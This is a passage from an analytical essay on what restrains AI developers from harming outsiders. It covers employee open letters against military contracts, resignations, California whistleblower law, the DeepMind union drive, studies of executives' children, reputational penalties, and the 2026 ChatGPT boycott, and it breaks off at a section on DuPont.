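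Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. The signatories said their confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Those agreements also made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the accusation was right.

Former staff had more success when they appealed to officials who could block their old employer's plans. In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees were among more than 30 people who asked California's attorney general to act against the company's restructuring (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Within two weeks OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, a decision it said it made after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Elon Musk was also suing to stop the change, so the letter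 may have made little difference on its own.

### Two campaigns against military contracts in 2026

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, employees at Google and OpenAI tried to stop their companies from taking its place. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged the two companies' leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or killing people without human oversight. It argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

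The letter gathered support quickly. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signatories gave their names. The total later reached almost 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. In March, Dean joined more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in filing a court brief in support of Anthropic. They warned that punishing the company would damage American competitiveness, an argument that people unconcerned about surveillance could also accept.

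OpenAI signed with the Pentagon regardless. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its work on hardware and robotics, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman then promised to tighten the contract's wording. By then, customers were also boycotting ChatGPT and outside lawyers were criticising the contract, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI changed because of its staff.

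In late April, Google went ahead with a contract that lets the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal by the time news of it leaked. A Google DeepMind researcher said the number later rose to about 1,000 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google replied in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to.

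According to the contract, Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He thought the contract was more permissive than OpenAI's, although OpenAI had published only part of its own. Google seems to have accepted weaker limits than OpenAI did, even though Google's employees had supplied most of the early signatures on "We Will Not Be Divided".

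| Campaign | Demand | Signatories | What it cost them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and stay out of war | About 3,000 | About a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse, and rivals took over the work |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | More than 700 | Little, since Microsoft had offered them jobs | Altman returned within five days |
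| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Let staff voice safety concerns | 13 | Kokotajlo had already risked about $1.7 million | OpenAI had already dropped its worst terms, and California later protected some reports |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Almost 1,000 | About half of early signatories gave their names, and Kalinowski resigned | OpenAI signed, then tightened its terms |
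| Google's classified contract, April 2026 | Reject the contract | About 600, later about 1,000 | Several criticised their employer publicly | Google signed |

The share of staff who signed matters more than the number. The OpenAI letter had fewer signatories than the Maven letter, but they made up more than 90 percent of the company's staff. The 3,000 Maven signatories were about 3.5 percent of the 85,000 employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The 1,000 people who signed in 2026 were only about 0.5 percent of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees, but they may have been a much larger share of the people Google needed to build Gemini.

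What employees request in a letter also matters. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Willison noted that the count later reached 1,324. Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. Signing a request that the chief executive supports takes little courage, and the signatories did not ask any company to give up a sale.

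Employees have protested much less about AI taking other people's jobs. One exception was an open letter in November 2025, in which more than 1,000 Amazon employees warned that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). They did not give their names, and the jobs they mentioned included their own. Amazon announced another 16,000 job cuts two months later.

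### Why Google's staff lost leverage after 2018

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks technology workers have less influence than they used to. Layoffs across the industry have made people more afraid of losing their jobs. Google alone announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023. Its staff also know that protesting can get them fired, because in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people over sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing.

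Employees also find it harder to learn what their company is doing and to reach people who might agree with them. The former engineer said that Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the 2026 contract, because Google never clearly told them that it was negotiating one or had signed it. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, but colleagues who had not heard of it could not object.

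OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had meanwhile agreed to similar terms, which made it harder for Google to refuse and let it argue that refusing would achieve nothing. When Google gave in to its staff in 2018, it risked a $9 million contract and future military business. If it had done so again in 2026, it might have risked a blacklisting like Anthropic's.

AI developers' threat to resign in protest weakens as the AI they build becomes able to do more of their work. The former engineer said companies want to put their money into AI and think it may even replace engineers. In the surveillance example, each researcher's departure cost the company $2 million. If AI could do enough of the researchers' work to halve that figure, losing all 60 would cost $60 million, less than the $100 million the contract would bring in.

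Belfield foresaw some of this in 2020, when he warned that universities were training many more specialists, that companies might need fewer highly skilled researchers as they moved from research to putting AI into products, and that newcomers might not share the community's values. But demand for talent also grew. By 2025, companies were offering a few star researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. A chief executive could still worry if one of them threatened to resign, but people with that much to lose may be less inclined to make the threat.

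Some employees have probably changed their minds, too. Belfield thought supporters of military work might become more united than its opponents. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 persuaded many people in technology that democracies need better weapons. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) notes signs that staff have become less resistant to military work. But it is impossible to tell from a shorter list of signatures how much of the change comes from fear and how much from agreement.

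### Which protests change a company's mind

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 disputes in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. The researchers chose well-documented cases of many kinds, so the results do not show how often protests succeed, but they suggest what helps. People did better when the harm had already happened and had a clear cause, when the organisation had a cheap alternative, and when someone could enforce a decision against it.

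Four disputes met the first two conditions and ended within a year. In one, Stanford's hospital used an algorithm that left front-line doctors out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. The doctors protested, and the hospital dropped the algorithm within days. The doctors could name the harm and were its victims, and a person could easily draw up a new list.

Employees who object to an AI contract on behalf of strangers are usually in a weaker position. The harm has not happened yet, it may happen in secret, and the project may be central to the company's business. Pi and colleagues found that visible, well-organised campaigns were not enough to overcome these obstacles. They contrast Maven, which Google gave up in the year the protest began, with Nimbus, where the dispute was still unresolved after five years.

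According to Pi and colleagues, Google had agreed in the Nimbus contract not to withdraw its services, so its employees were demanding something the company could do only by breaking a legal agreement. A customer can usually enforce a promise like that, whereas outsiders usually can't enforce a company's promise to avoid harmful work, such as the one Google made in 2018.

One protest over surveillance abroad succeeded after evidence of harm emerged. Microsoft employees had campaigned for more than a year against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired several of them. In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut off the unit's access to some cloud and AI services. It kept its other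 business with the Israeli military, and the unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon. The protests helped keep attention on the issue, but Microsoft acted only after journalists described a specific customer breaking its rules.

Pi and colleagues also warn that victories can be partial or temporary, and advise campaigners to treat enforcement as a separate stage. Google's staff won a weapons pledge in 2018 but had no way to enforce it when the company dropped it in 2025. When the harm has not yet appeared, Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners first gather evidence and press for procedural safeguards instead of demanding that a company withdraw at once. The DeepMind researcher had reached a similar conclusion and hoped to use "the little leverage that exists" to make Google more open about its military work.

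### Who is left when the objectors leave

Resigning is often the most convincing protest an employee can make, because it is a greater sacrifice than signing a letter. It also frees people to speak and shows colleagues that someone who knew the project well could not accept it. Kalinowski's resignation made news because of her seniority. A resignation that nobody hears about, like Joseph Rotblat's from the Manhattan Project, has little effect beyond the loss of one person's work.

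But each departure also removes a person who might have objected next time. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 would oppose a surveillance contract. If ten of them quit over one project and the company replaces them with people who don't mind such work, only ten potential objectors remain for the next. The company has become harder to restrain from within, even though nobody has changed their mind. Belfield describes the choice using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", or leaving an organisation, and "voice", or trying to change it from inside. Employees who leave give up their voice, although a credible threat to leave can make managers listen.

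OpenAI's history fits this worry. Several of its most safety-minded leaders left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded his team. That August, Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there had left. These departures don't prove that OpenAI's remaining staff were less cautious, since the company hired other safety researchers and some people may have left for ordinary reasons.

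Cautious employees who leave may continue their work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, which later refused the military terms that OpenAI accepted. Staff need to agree with one another to influence their employer. If cautious people gather at one company, they can create that agreement there, but staff at its rivals lose it. This helps when the careful company can prevent a harm alone, but much less when any company could cause the disaster, because the people best placed to object would no longer work at the companies most likely to cause it.

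Someone deciding whether to leave has to consider what they could achieve by staying. A safety researcher who can delay a dangerous release may do more good inside the company. An engineer has less reason to stay if their work mainly improves a surveillance product and managers ignore their objections. One risk of staying is that people can keep telling themselves they will speak up next time. An employee could guard against this by deciding in advance which contract or decision would make them leave.

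### What whistleblower law covers

Legal protection makes it less risky for employees to inform outsiders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide an anonymous reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

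The act protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the act or that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk must involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The act lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, and excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

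These definitions cover disasters that developers might share much better than those that would spare them. The act does not protect an engineer who reports that her employer's software will put a million clerks out of work, or a researcher alarmed by lawful military surveillance. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, but selling software that replaces clerks is legal. Neither law gives employees a general right to disclose a company's secrets to a reporter.

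Disclosure to the press can still matter a great deal. Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that stronger whistleblower protection could help the public discover harms that companies hide behind trade secrets. She cites Christopher Wylie, who risked a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement when he revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed his disclosure. An AI engineer who revealed a secret surveillance contract today would run a similar risk.

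Whistleblower law protects investors better than it protects most outsiders. Federal law has long shielded employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, this has covered an employee who reports that the company misled shareholders about the safety of its models. It would not cover an employee who reports that a product will hurt strangers if Anthropic has told shareholders the truth about that danger.

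### The union drive at Google DeepMind

A union could make staff protest less dependent on individual courage by keeping members' names private, paying for lawyers and negotiating on everyone's behalf. Unions are rare at American technology companies. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 American organisers and describes layoffs, retaliation and labour law as serious obstacles. An American union usually has to win a majority vote at each company before it can bargain there. Google's parent company has had a minority union since 2021, but that union cannot negotiate a contract for the workforce. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that AI and immigration enforcement are giving Silicon Valley's office workers new reasons to organise.

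Google DeepMind's staff in London got further in May 2026, when they asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, mainly because of its work for the Israeli and American militaries. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that 98 percent had voted in favour, but only CWU members took part. Google told Fortune (2026) that its staff as a whole had not voted to unionise.

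Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Staff came away from the talks feeling that the company was not taking them seriously. On November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot binding on the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Google had also begun letting another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of access, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

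Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on December 1 that about 1,200 people would vote soon and that the unions needed more votes for than against. The organisers want an agreement that would let employees refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or spy on people. Employees who used this right would keep their jobs, so the company would no longer lose its objectors every time it took on a harmful project.

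Winning the ballot would not guarantee that right. When the government orders a British employer to recognise a union, the employer only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. British law protects strikes over matters such as working conditions and how an employer allocates work, but not purely political strikes. DeepMind's staff would therefore probably have stronger legal protection if they went on strike over an order to work on a weapon than over Google's decision to sell one. Even if they won a right to refuse, Google could give the work to employees in other countries. The agreement would then do little to protect outsiders unless enough of those employees also refused.

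## Concern for family and for reputation

Union organisers at Google DeepMind want a right to refuse military work because they could not persuade the company's leaders to refuse it. Leaders who feel little for distant strangers may still love their children and care what the public thinks of them. Concern for family can change a developer's decision if the people harmed might include the developer's relatives, and concern for reputation can change it if other people find out what the developer did and respond.

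### When relatives would be exposed

Concern for family adds to self-preservation only if a disaster that spared the developer could still harm a relative. Money rules out many such cases. If office software put millions of clerks out of work, a founder whose brother was a bookkeeper could easily afford to replace the brother's salary. Distance rules out others, as it did for DuPont's executives in Delaware, who did not drink the water that their plant in West Virginia contaminated. Even when relatives are exposed, they can often avoid the danger. The Boeing employees who would not put their families on a 737 MAX could book a different aircraft, and they kept working.

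Relatives abroad are harder to protect. An engineer in California whose parents live under a government that jails its critics may object to selling that government surveillance software for reasons her colleagues never consider. But she could also keep quiet for fear that the police will punish her parents for what she says.

In the decision rule set out earlier, family ties are part of r, the value of what a developer keeps by holding back. How much they add depends on how likely the disaster is to reach a relative. Suppose a founder would personally gain $20 million from selling a surveillance system to the country where his sister lives. He would pay $50 million to keep her out of prison, and refusing the sale would lower the chance of mass arrests by ten percentage points. If the police would arrest one person in a thousand, his concern for her would be worth only $5,000 in this decision.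 If she were a prominent dissident whom they would certainly arrest, it would be worth $5 million, still less than his gain from the sale.

People will give up far more for a close relative than for a stranger, but they have few close relatives. Concern for strangers can in principle grow with every additional victim, whereas concern for family grows only with the risk to those few relatives and stops growing once they are certain to suffer.

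A large fortune can protect several generations of descendants. If a founder with $4 billion had two children, and each descendant also had two, the eight great-grandchildren could each inherit $500 million even if the fortune did no more than keep its value. An engineer with $2 million and as many descendants would leave each great-grandchild $250,000, so the engineer has much more reason to fear a future in which nobody pays for human work.

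An inheritance is useful only while courts enforce property rights, though. If a few people used AI to put themselves above the law, or if humanity gradually lost control of the economy, the founder's great-grandchildren could be as helpless as anyone else's. Concern for family therefore gives rich developers a better reason to prevent a permanent loss of political control than to prevent unemployment. It could also have the opposite effect on a founder who expects his family to be among the few above the law.

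### Whether parenthood makes people care more about the future

The legacy hypothesis is that having children makes people more concerned about the world they will leave behind. Researchers have mostly tested it on environmental issues, where much of the harm also comes later and falls on other people.

*The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* (Thomas, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) used a British survey that questioned the same people repeatedly. Of 18,176 respondents, 1,656 had a child between the first round, in 2009–2010, and the fourth, about three years later, and for 740 of them it was their first. The survey asked about three attitudes to a green lifestyle and eleven habits, such as switching off lights and taking fewer flights.

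New parents kept up a few environmentally friendly habits slightly less often than before. The only sign that parenthood increased concern for the environment was a small increase in the wish to live more sustainably after a first child, and only among people who were already more concerned than most. Habits are an imperfect measure of concern, because a parent who starts driving to the nursery may still worry about the climate.

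In a German study of concern about the environment and climate, Nicole Kapelle and Gundula Zoch followed 12,198 people from two years before a child's birth to ten years after it, using annual interviews from 1984 to 2020. On average, parents became slightly less concerned around the birth and returned to their earlier level once the child reached school age, according to the University of Oldenburg's *Does the birth of a child really change parents' environmental and climate concerns?* (2025). Zoch thinks life with a newborn pushes other worries aside.

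Some groups differed from the average. Fathers became significantly more worried about climate change, while mothers became less worried. Parents with a university education and a child at primary school were more concerned about the environment and the climate than before they had children. Most leaders of AI companies are university-educated men, so parenthood may affect them more than it affects most people. But the researchers could not tell what caused the differences between mothers and fathers, and someone can worry more without giving anything up.

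### Chief executives with daughters

Research on executives is closer to the question because it covers what their companies do. *Shaped by Their Daughters* (Cronqvist and Yu, 2017) studied the largest listed companies in the United States from 1992 to 2012. It matched data on the 1,084 children of 416 chief executives with ratings of each company's social responsibility from the research firm KLD. Cronqvist and Yu expected daughters to matter because women may care more about other people than men do, and parents may adopt some of their children's preferences. Since parents rarely choose a baby's sex, comparing executives with and without daughters is closer to an experiment than most research on executives' values.

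When the chief executive had a daughter, the company's social responsibility rating was about 9.1 percent higher, compared with a median company, after allowing for differences in industry, company and family size, among other things. This was about a quarter of the effect of having a female chief executive. Cronqvist and Yu also expressed it as extra spending on social responsibility of 10.4 percent of net income a year, which seems implausibly large for the effect of having a daughter. The estimate was similar when they looked only at companies that had changed chief executive, and executives' political preferences did not explain it.

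These results warrant caution. A draft that Posner (2015) summarised gave an effect of 11.9 percent, so the size of the effect depends partly on the analysis. The executives averaged 2.6 children each, so most must have had at least one daughter, and the comparison relies on a fairly small group who had none. The ratings also improved most for diversity, the environment and employee relations. Employees are counterparties, and a company can score well for how it treats them while its products harm outsiders.

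Nobody seems to have repeated the test on American executives and overturned the result, but research on politicians gives some reason for doubt. Earlier work had found that American legislators with daughters voted more liberally. Costa, Greenlee and colleagues (2019) found in *Family Ties?* that, once they accounted for party, having a daughter did not predict whether congressmen supported women's issues or bills sponsored by women. If party discipline can override a congressman's feelings as a father, pressure from investors might also override a chief executive's.

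Children can also make executives less generous. *Fatherhood and Managerial Style* (Dahl, Dezsö and Ross, 2012) tracked wages at all but the smallest Danish companies between 1996 and 2006. After a male chief executive had a child, he generally paid his employees less and himself more, but employees' pay rose after the birth of a first daughter. In general, employees' pay fell by only 0.2 percent, or 0.4 percent after the birth of a son, according to HCAMag's *Weirdly, the gender of your CEO's children*.

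Dahl and colleagues suggest that a new father wants to secure more resources for his family. In the decision rule, this makes him value the private gain from going ahead more highly. Similarly, Liao, Nguyen and Pawlina (2022), in *Family to Firm Expansion*, found that chief executives of large American companies were more inclined to expand them if they had more children. These executives also tended to make cash flow less risky, so parenthood may encourage caution about the company's own survival but not about anybody else's.

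Carbon emissions are a better test of concern for outsiders than ratings, because most of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the company. Homroy (2022), in *GHG emissions and firm performance*, examined large British companies from 2007 to 2017 and found that emissions fell by 10 percent after a company appointed a chief executive with a daughter. However, companies that cut their emissions also became more profitable, partly because they used less energy. Executives with daughters may just have been quicker to notice these savings, so the finding does not show that they would give up profit to protect outsiders.

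Evidence on family-owned companies suggests that the cost matters a great deal. *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,769 companies in 35 countries outside the United States. A family that controls a company can ignore shareholders who want higher profits, so its own values should have more influence on what the company does. The researchers used AI to search public sources for signs that each family cared about the environment, such as donations, campaigning and green investments outside the company.

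Compared with companies that had no controlling owner, those controlled by families with weak environmental preferences emitted about 25 percent more carbon, and those controlled by families with strong preferences emitted about the same amount. Companies in the second group emitted less, by 10 to 24 percent, only where cutting emissions was probably cheap. Where cuts were probably expensive, family companies emitted roughly 20 to 50 percent more, whatever the family's preferences. Dyck and colleagues had to infer the cost of cuts from a company's country and industry, so they call this part of their evidence suggestive.

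Several AI companies also have founders whom shareholders cannot easily overrule. The carbon figures suggest that such founders might accept a cheap safeguard against hacking to protect people they will never meet, but give much less reason to expect them to stop selling software that replaces clerks.

A child can also influence an executive by arguing. Fortune (2019) described research from the University of North Carolina in which children who pressed their parents about climate change shifted their parents' views. Daughters were especially persuasive, and the parents who had cared least beforehand changed most. Children can have this influence even when the family is in no danger. A teenager whose mother sells surveillance software to the police may be ashamed of it even if the police will never read the family's messages. An executive cannot buy protection from a child's shame as easily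 as from unemployment, but the child has to know about the contract to feel ashamed of it.

### What AI leaders say about their own children

Sam Altman became a father in early 2025. According to *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now* (Smith, 2025), he said that fatherhood had "totally rewired all of my priorities" and that people were glad because they expected him to make better decisions for humanity. Altman himself was more cautious about how much had changed. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that he had really wanted to get it right before his son was born and "I still really want to, now."

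OpenAI's conduct since then does not show whether fatherhood has made Altman more cautious, because nobody can tell what he would have done without a child. The company has accepted business from the Pentagon and kept selling software that automates office work, but it also shelved a model that fell short of its safety standards. Altman also does not seem to think his son is especially at risk. Fortune reported his view that the boy will never know a world in which computers were not smarter than he is, and will not find this strange because people adapt.

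Other leaders have spoken about whether to have children. According to Digital Today, Demis Hassabis called having children "a really wonderful idea", while Dario Amodei acknowledged that uncertainty gave people reasons to hesitate but advised them to "just do what you were going to do". People who thought their children would probably die young might sound more alarmed, but chief executives have reasons to sound calm in public.

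AI leaders' career advice to their children shows how concern for family can leave a product unchanged. Khanna's *What AI CEOs Are Telling Their Kids* summarises a Wall Street Journal article in which AI leaders described what they told their children about work. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, emphasised kindness and communication, which she expects AI not to replace. This advice could help her own children find work in an automated economy, but it would not create more jobs for other people's children.

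Technology executives have also kept their children away from products they sell. According to BlueSky Thinking, Steve Jobs told a reporter that his children had not used Apple's iPad and that "we limit how much technology our kids use at home". Altman has said he hopes an interviewer's son does not use AI yet, and that fatherhood has hugely changed how he feels about small children using iPads and algorithmic feeds, according to Fox News.

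This isn't necessarily hypocritical. A brewer can keep beer from his children and still believe that adults should be free to drink it. Altman also publicly gave other parents the advice he follows himself. But an executive who can protect his own family with a rule at home, at no cost to the company, has less reason to change the product. Protecting everyone's children would mean designing it differently or turning some users away, which would cost the company money.

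### How a company loses its reputation

Reputation can restrain people who have no children and no conscience, provided that losing it is expensive. Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor at the University of Washington, has spent decades measuring what companies lose when their misconduct becomes public. His account of how the loss occurs has four steps:

1. A company earns extra profit because its counterparties trust it. Customers pay more for a product they expect to work, for example, and lenders charge less interest.
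2. Misconduct comes to light, and counterparties conclude that the company may cheat them too.
3. They change their terms to protect themselves. Customers leave or demand discounts, lenders raise their rates, and suppliers ask for payment in advance.
4. Investors expect lower profits in future, so the share price falls at once.

Karpoff calculates the reputational loss by taking the total loss in the company's market value and subtracting the legal penalties. In cases of accounting fraud, he also subtracts the false value that the fraud had added, since the shares would have lost that anyway once investors learned the truth.

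Xerox, the photocopier company, shows how large a reputational loss can be. American regulators said that between 1997 and 2000 it had recorded more than $3 billion of revenue too early, which raised its pre-tax profits by about $1.5 billion. Its shares lost roughly $5 billion in value as the news emerged, and Karpoff attributes most of this to lost reputation. A rough check supports him. Xerox paid regulators a $10 million fine and later paid shareholders $670 million to settle their lawsuit. Subtracting both payments and all $1.5 billion of premature profit leaves about $2.8 billion, or 56 percent of the loss. Xerox's business was also struggling at the time, so other bad news may account for some of the remainder.

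Xerox depended on its investors and lenders, who had the most reason to distrust it. They had used its accounts to decide what to pay for its shares and how much interest to charge, and they now had to wonder what else was false. Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found the same pattern in 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misrepresenting their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than seven times as large.

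Pollution has a very different effect. A customer who buys paint from a factory that poisons a river still gets good paint, and the people downstream may never have bought any, so they can't respond by changing the terms on which they do business with the factory. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies' market value fell significantly when they broke environmental laws, but by about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties, which left little or no reputational loss.

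*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the original result and repeated the analysis with newer data. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational loss was still statistically insignificant on average. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value. Nearly all the deterrence against pollution came from the law, and large companies had less to fear from it.

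The polluters in these studies had broken the law, so they at least had to pay something. An AI company that lawfully sells software to replace clerks faces no fine, and in Karpoff's account its reputation should not suffer either. Its customers are employers who want to cut staff, and a reputation for replacing clerks cheaply will attract more of them. Similarly, a dictatorship's police will not lose trust in a company that sells them surveillance software because dissidents are in prison.

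Reputation should restrain developers more when harm to outsiders reveals a danger to customers. If criminals used a company's AI agent to shut down a hospital abroad, businesses that ran the same agent on their own networks might fear they were next. Secrecy can also worry customers, because a company that deceives the public about its product may deceive them as well.

### The ChatGPT boycott

Customers can also punish a company because they care about its victims, a motive that Karpoff's account largely excludes. The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT is a useful test. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on Friday, February 27, just after Anthropic was blacklisted for its refusal. The next day, uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app in the United States rose by 295 percent, compared with a usual daily change of about 9 percent, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower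 reported in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Downloads fell by 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday.

People also complained publicly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store grew by 775 percent that Saturday. A campaign called QuitGPT mobilised more than 1.5 million people, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal Raises Military AI Ethics Concerns* (2026). That figure may include people who signed up but kept using ChatGPT.

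Some of the movement rewarded Anthropic rather than punished OpenAI. Claude's American downloads had already risen 37 percent on the Friday, then rose another 51 percent on the Saturday, when it overtook ChatGPT as the country's most downloaded app. Refusing the Pentagon therefore earned Anthropic some goodwill, although Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on its business unclear. The dispute also gave Anthropic a great deal of free publicity.

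The boycott involved a small share of ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide after the backlash, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*. If all 1.5 million people in the campaign had been daily users and left for good, the loss would equal about 0.6 percent of that number. Many people use ChatGPT for free, so losing them costs OpenAI little revenue.

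The published measurements cover only the first days, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how many people came back, which matters as much as how many left. Suppose a surveillance contract would earn a company $100 million, and 500,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month cancel in protest. The company loses $10 million a month, so the subscribers would have to stay away for ten months to offset what the contract earns. A company that expected them to return after a few weeks could keep the contract and wait.

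OpenAI responded quickly. Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, and called the government's treatment of Anthropic a "very bad decision". OpenAI kept the contract but promised to tighten its wording on surveillance of Americans. Customers were only part of the reason, because staff and lawyers were also objecting.

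That concession fits Karpoff's account better than the boycott itself seems to. An American who confided in ChatGPT about her health or her politics had reason to fear being surveilled herself. Foreigners whom the military might target had little influence over OpenAI's sales in the United States, and the new wording didn't protect them. Some customers surely acted out of concern for strangers, but the terms that changed protected people like the customers themselves.

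The boycott was also unusually easy to join, because customers could switch in minutes to a comparable product from a company that had just refused the same demand. If Anthropic had accepted, customers would have had to choose between two companies with military contracts or give up a tool they liked. A bank that has built its call centre around one company's AI would find it much harder to leave. Customers who object to job-replacing software would have no leading developer to switch to, since all of them sell it.

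### Personal standing and the wish to be remembered well

A chief executive may care about losing respect even when the company loses no money. That concern depends on whose respect the executive wants, and people have some choice about that. A scientist who hopes to be welcome at conferences will worry if colleagues consider military surveillance shameful. An executive who spends his time with investors and other founders may win their admiration by releasing a product first. The Center for AI Safety's statement against Anthropic did not stop the company's leaders from listing its shares the next day, when investors were eager to buy them.

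People can even earn their colleagues' respect for harmful work. Engineers may admire a system for sorting intercepted messages because it is efficient, without asking who reads the results.

The wish to be remembered well could restrain an executive more than concern for colleagues' opinions does, since future generations might judge more severely. The psychologist Lisa Zaval and her colleagues tested this motive in an experiment described by Thomas and colleagues. They asked some participants to write about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. Those participants then expressed stronger belief in climate change and more willingness to act on it. They also donated more to an environmental organisation, though the sums were modest and the donations were made shortly after the writing.

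An executive who wants to be remembered well may still favour going ahead. People remember inventors, but rarely learn the names of those who prevented a disaster by not inventing something, because no disaster occurred. Joseph Rotblat became famous after leaving the Manhattan Project and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, but he earned the prize through decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons. Someone who believes that AI will cure diseases can expect far more gratitude for building it than for waiting.

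Regret may also come too late. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the usual excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Evidently, people can use the replacement argument to excuse their past work to themselves as well as to others.

A rich person can also repair a legacy without changing the business that damaged it. Alfred Nobel made his fortune from explosives and left most of it in his will to fund the Nobel Prizes. A popular story says he did so after a newspaper mistakenly published an obituary condemning him for profiting from death, though historians have struggled to confirm it. The prizes have done a great deal for his reputation, and funding them through his will did not require him to give up any sales. An AI founder who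 has already promised most of his fortune to charity may expect posterity to be just as forgiving.

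## How other industries acted when strangers bore the harm

DuPont began in 1802 as an American gunpowder maker and became a giant chemical producer with a reputation for treating people well and thinking long term. Yet for six decades it released a toxic chemical into the air, soil and drinking water around one of its factories. Lawsuits later made thousands of its internal documents public, so outsiders can see what its managers knew and how little it would have cost them to take more care.

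### What DuPont knew in 1984

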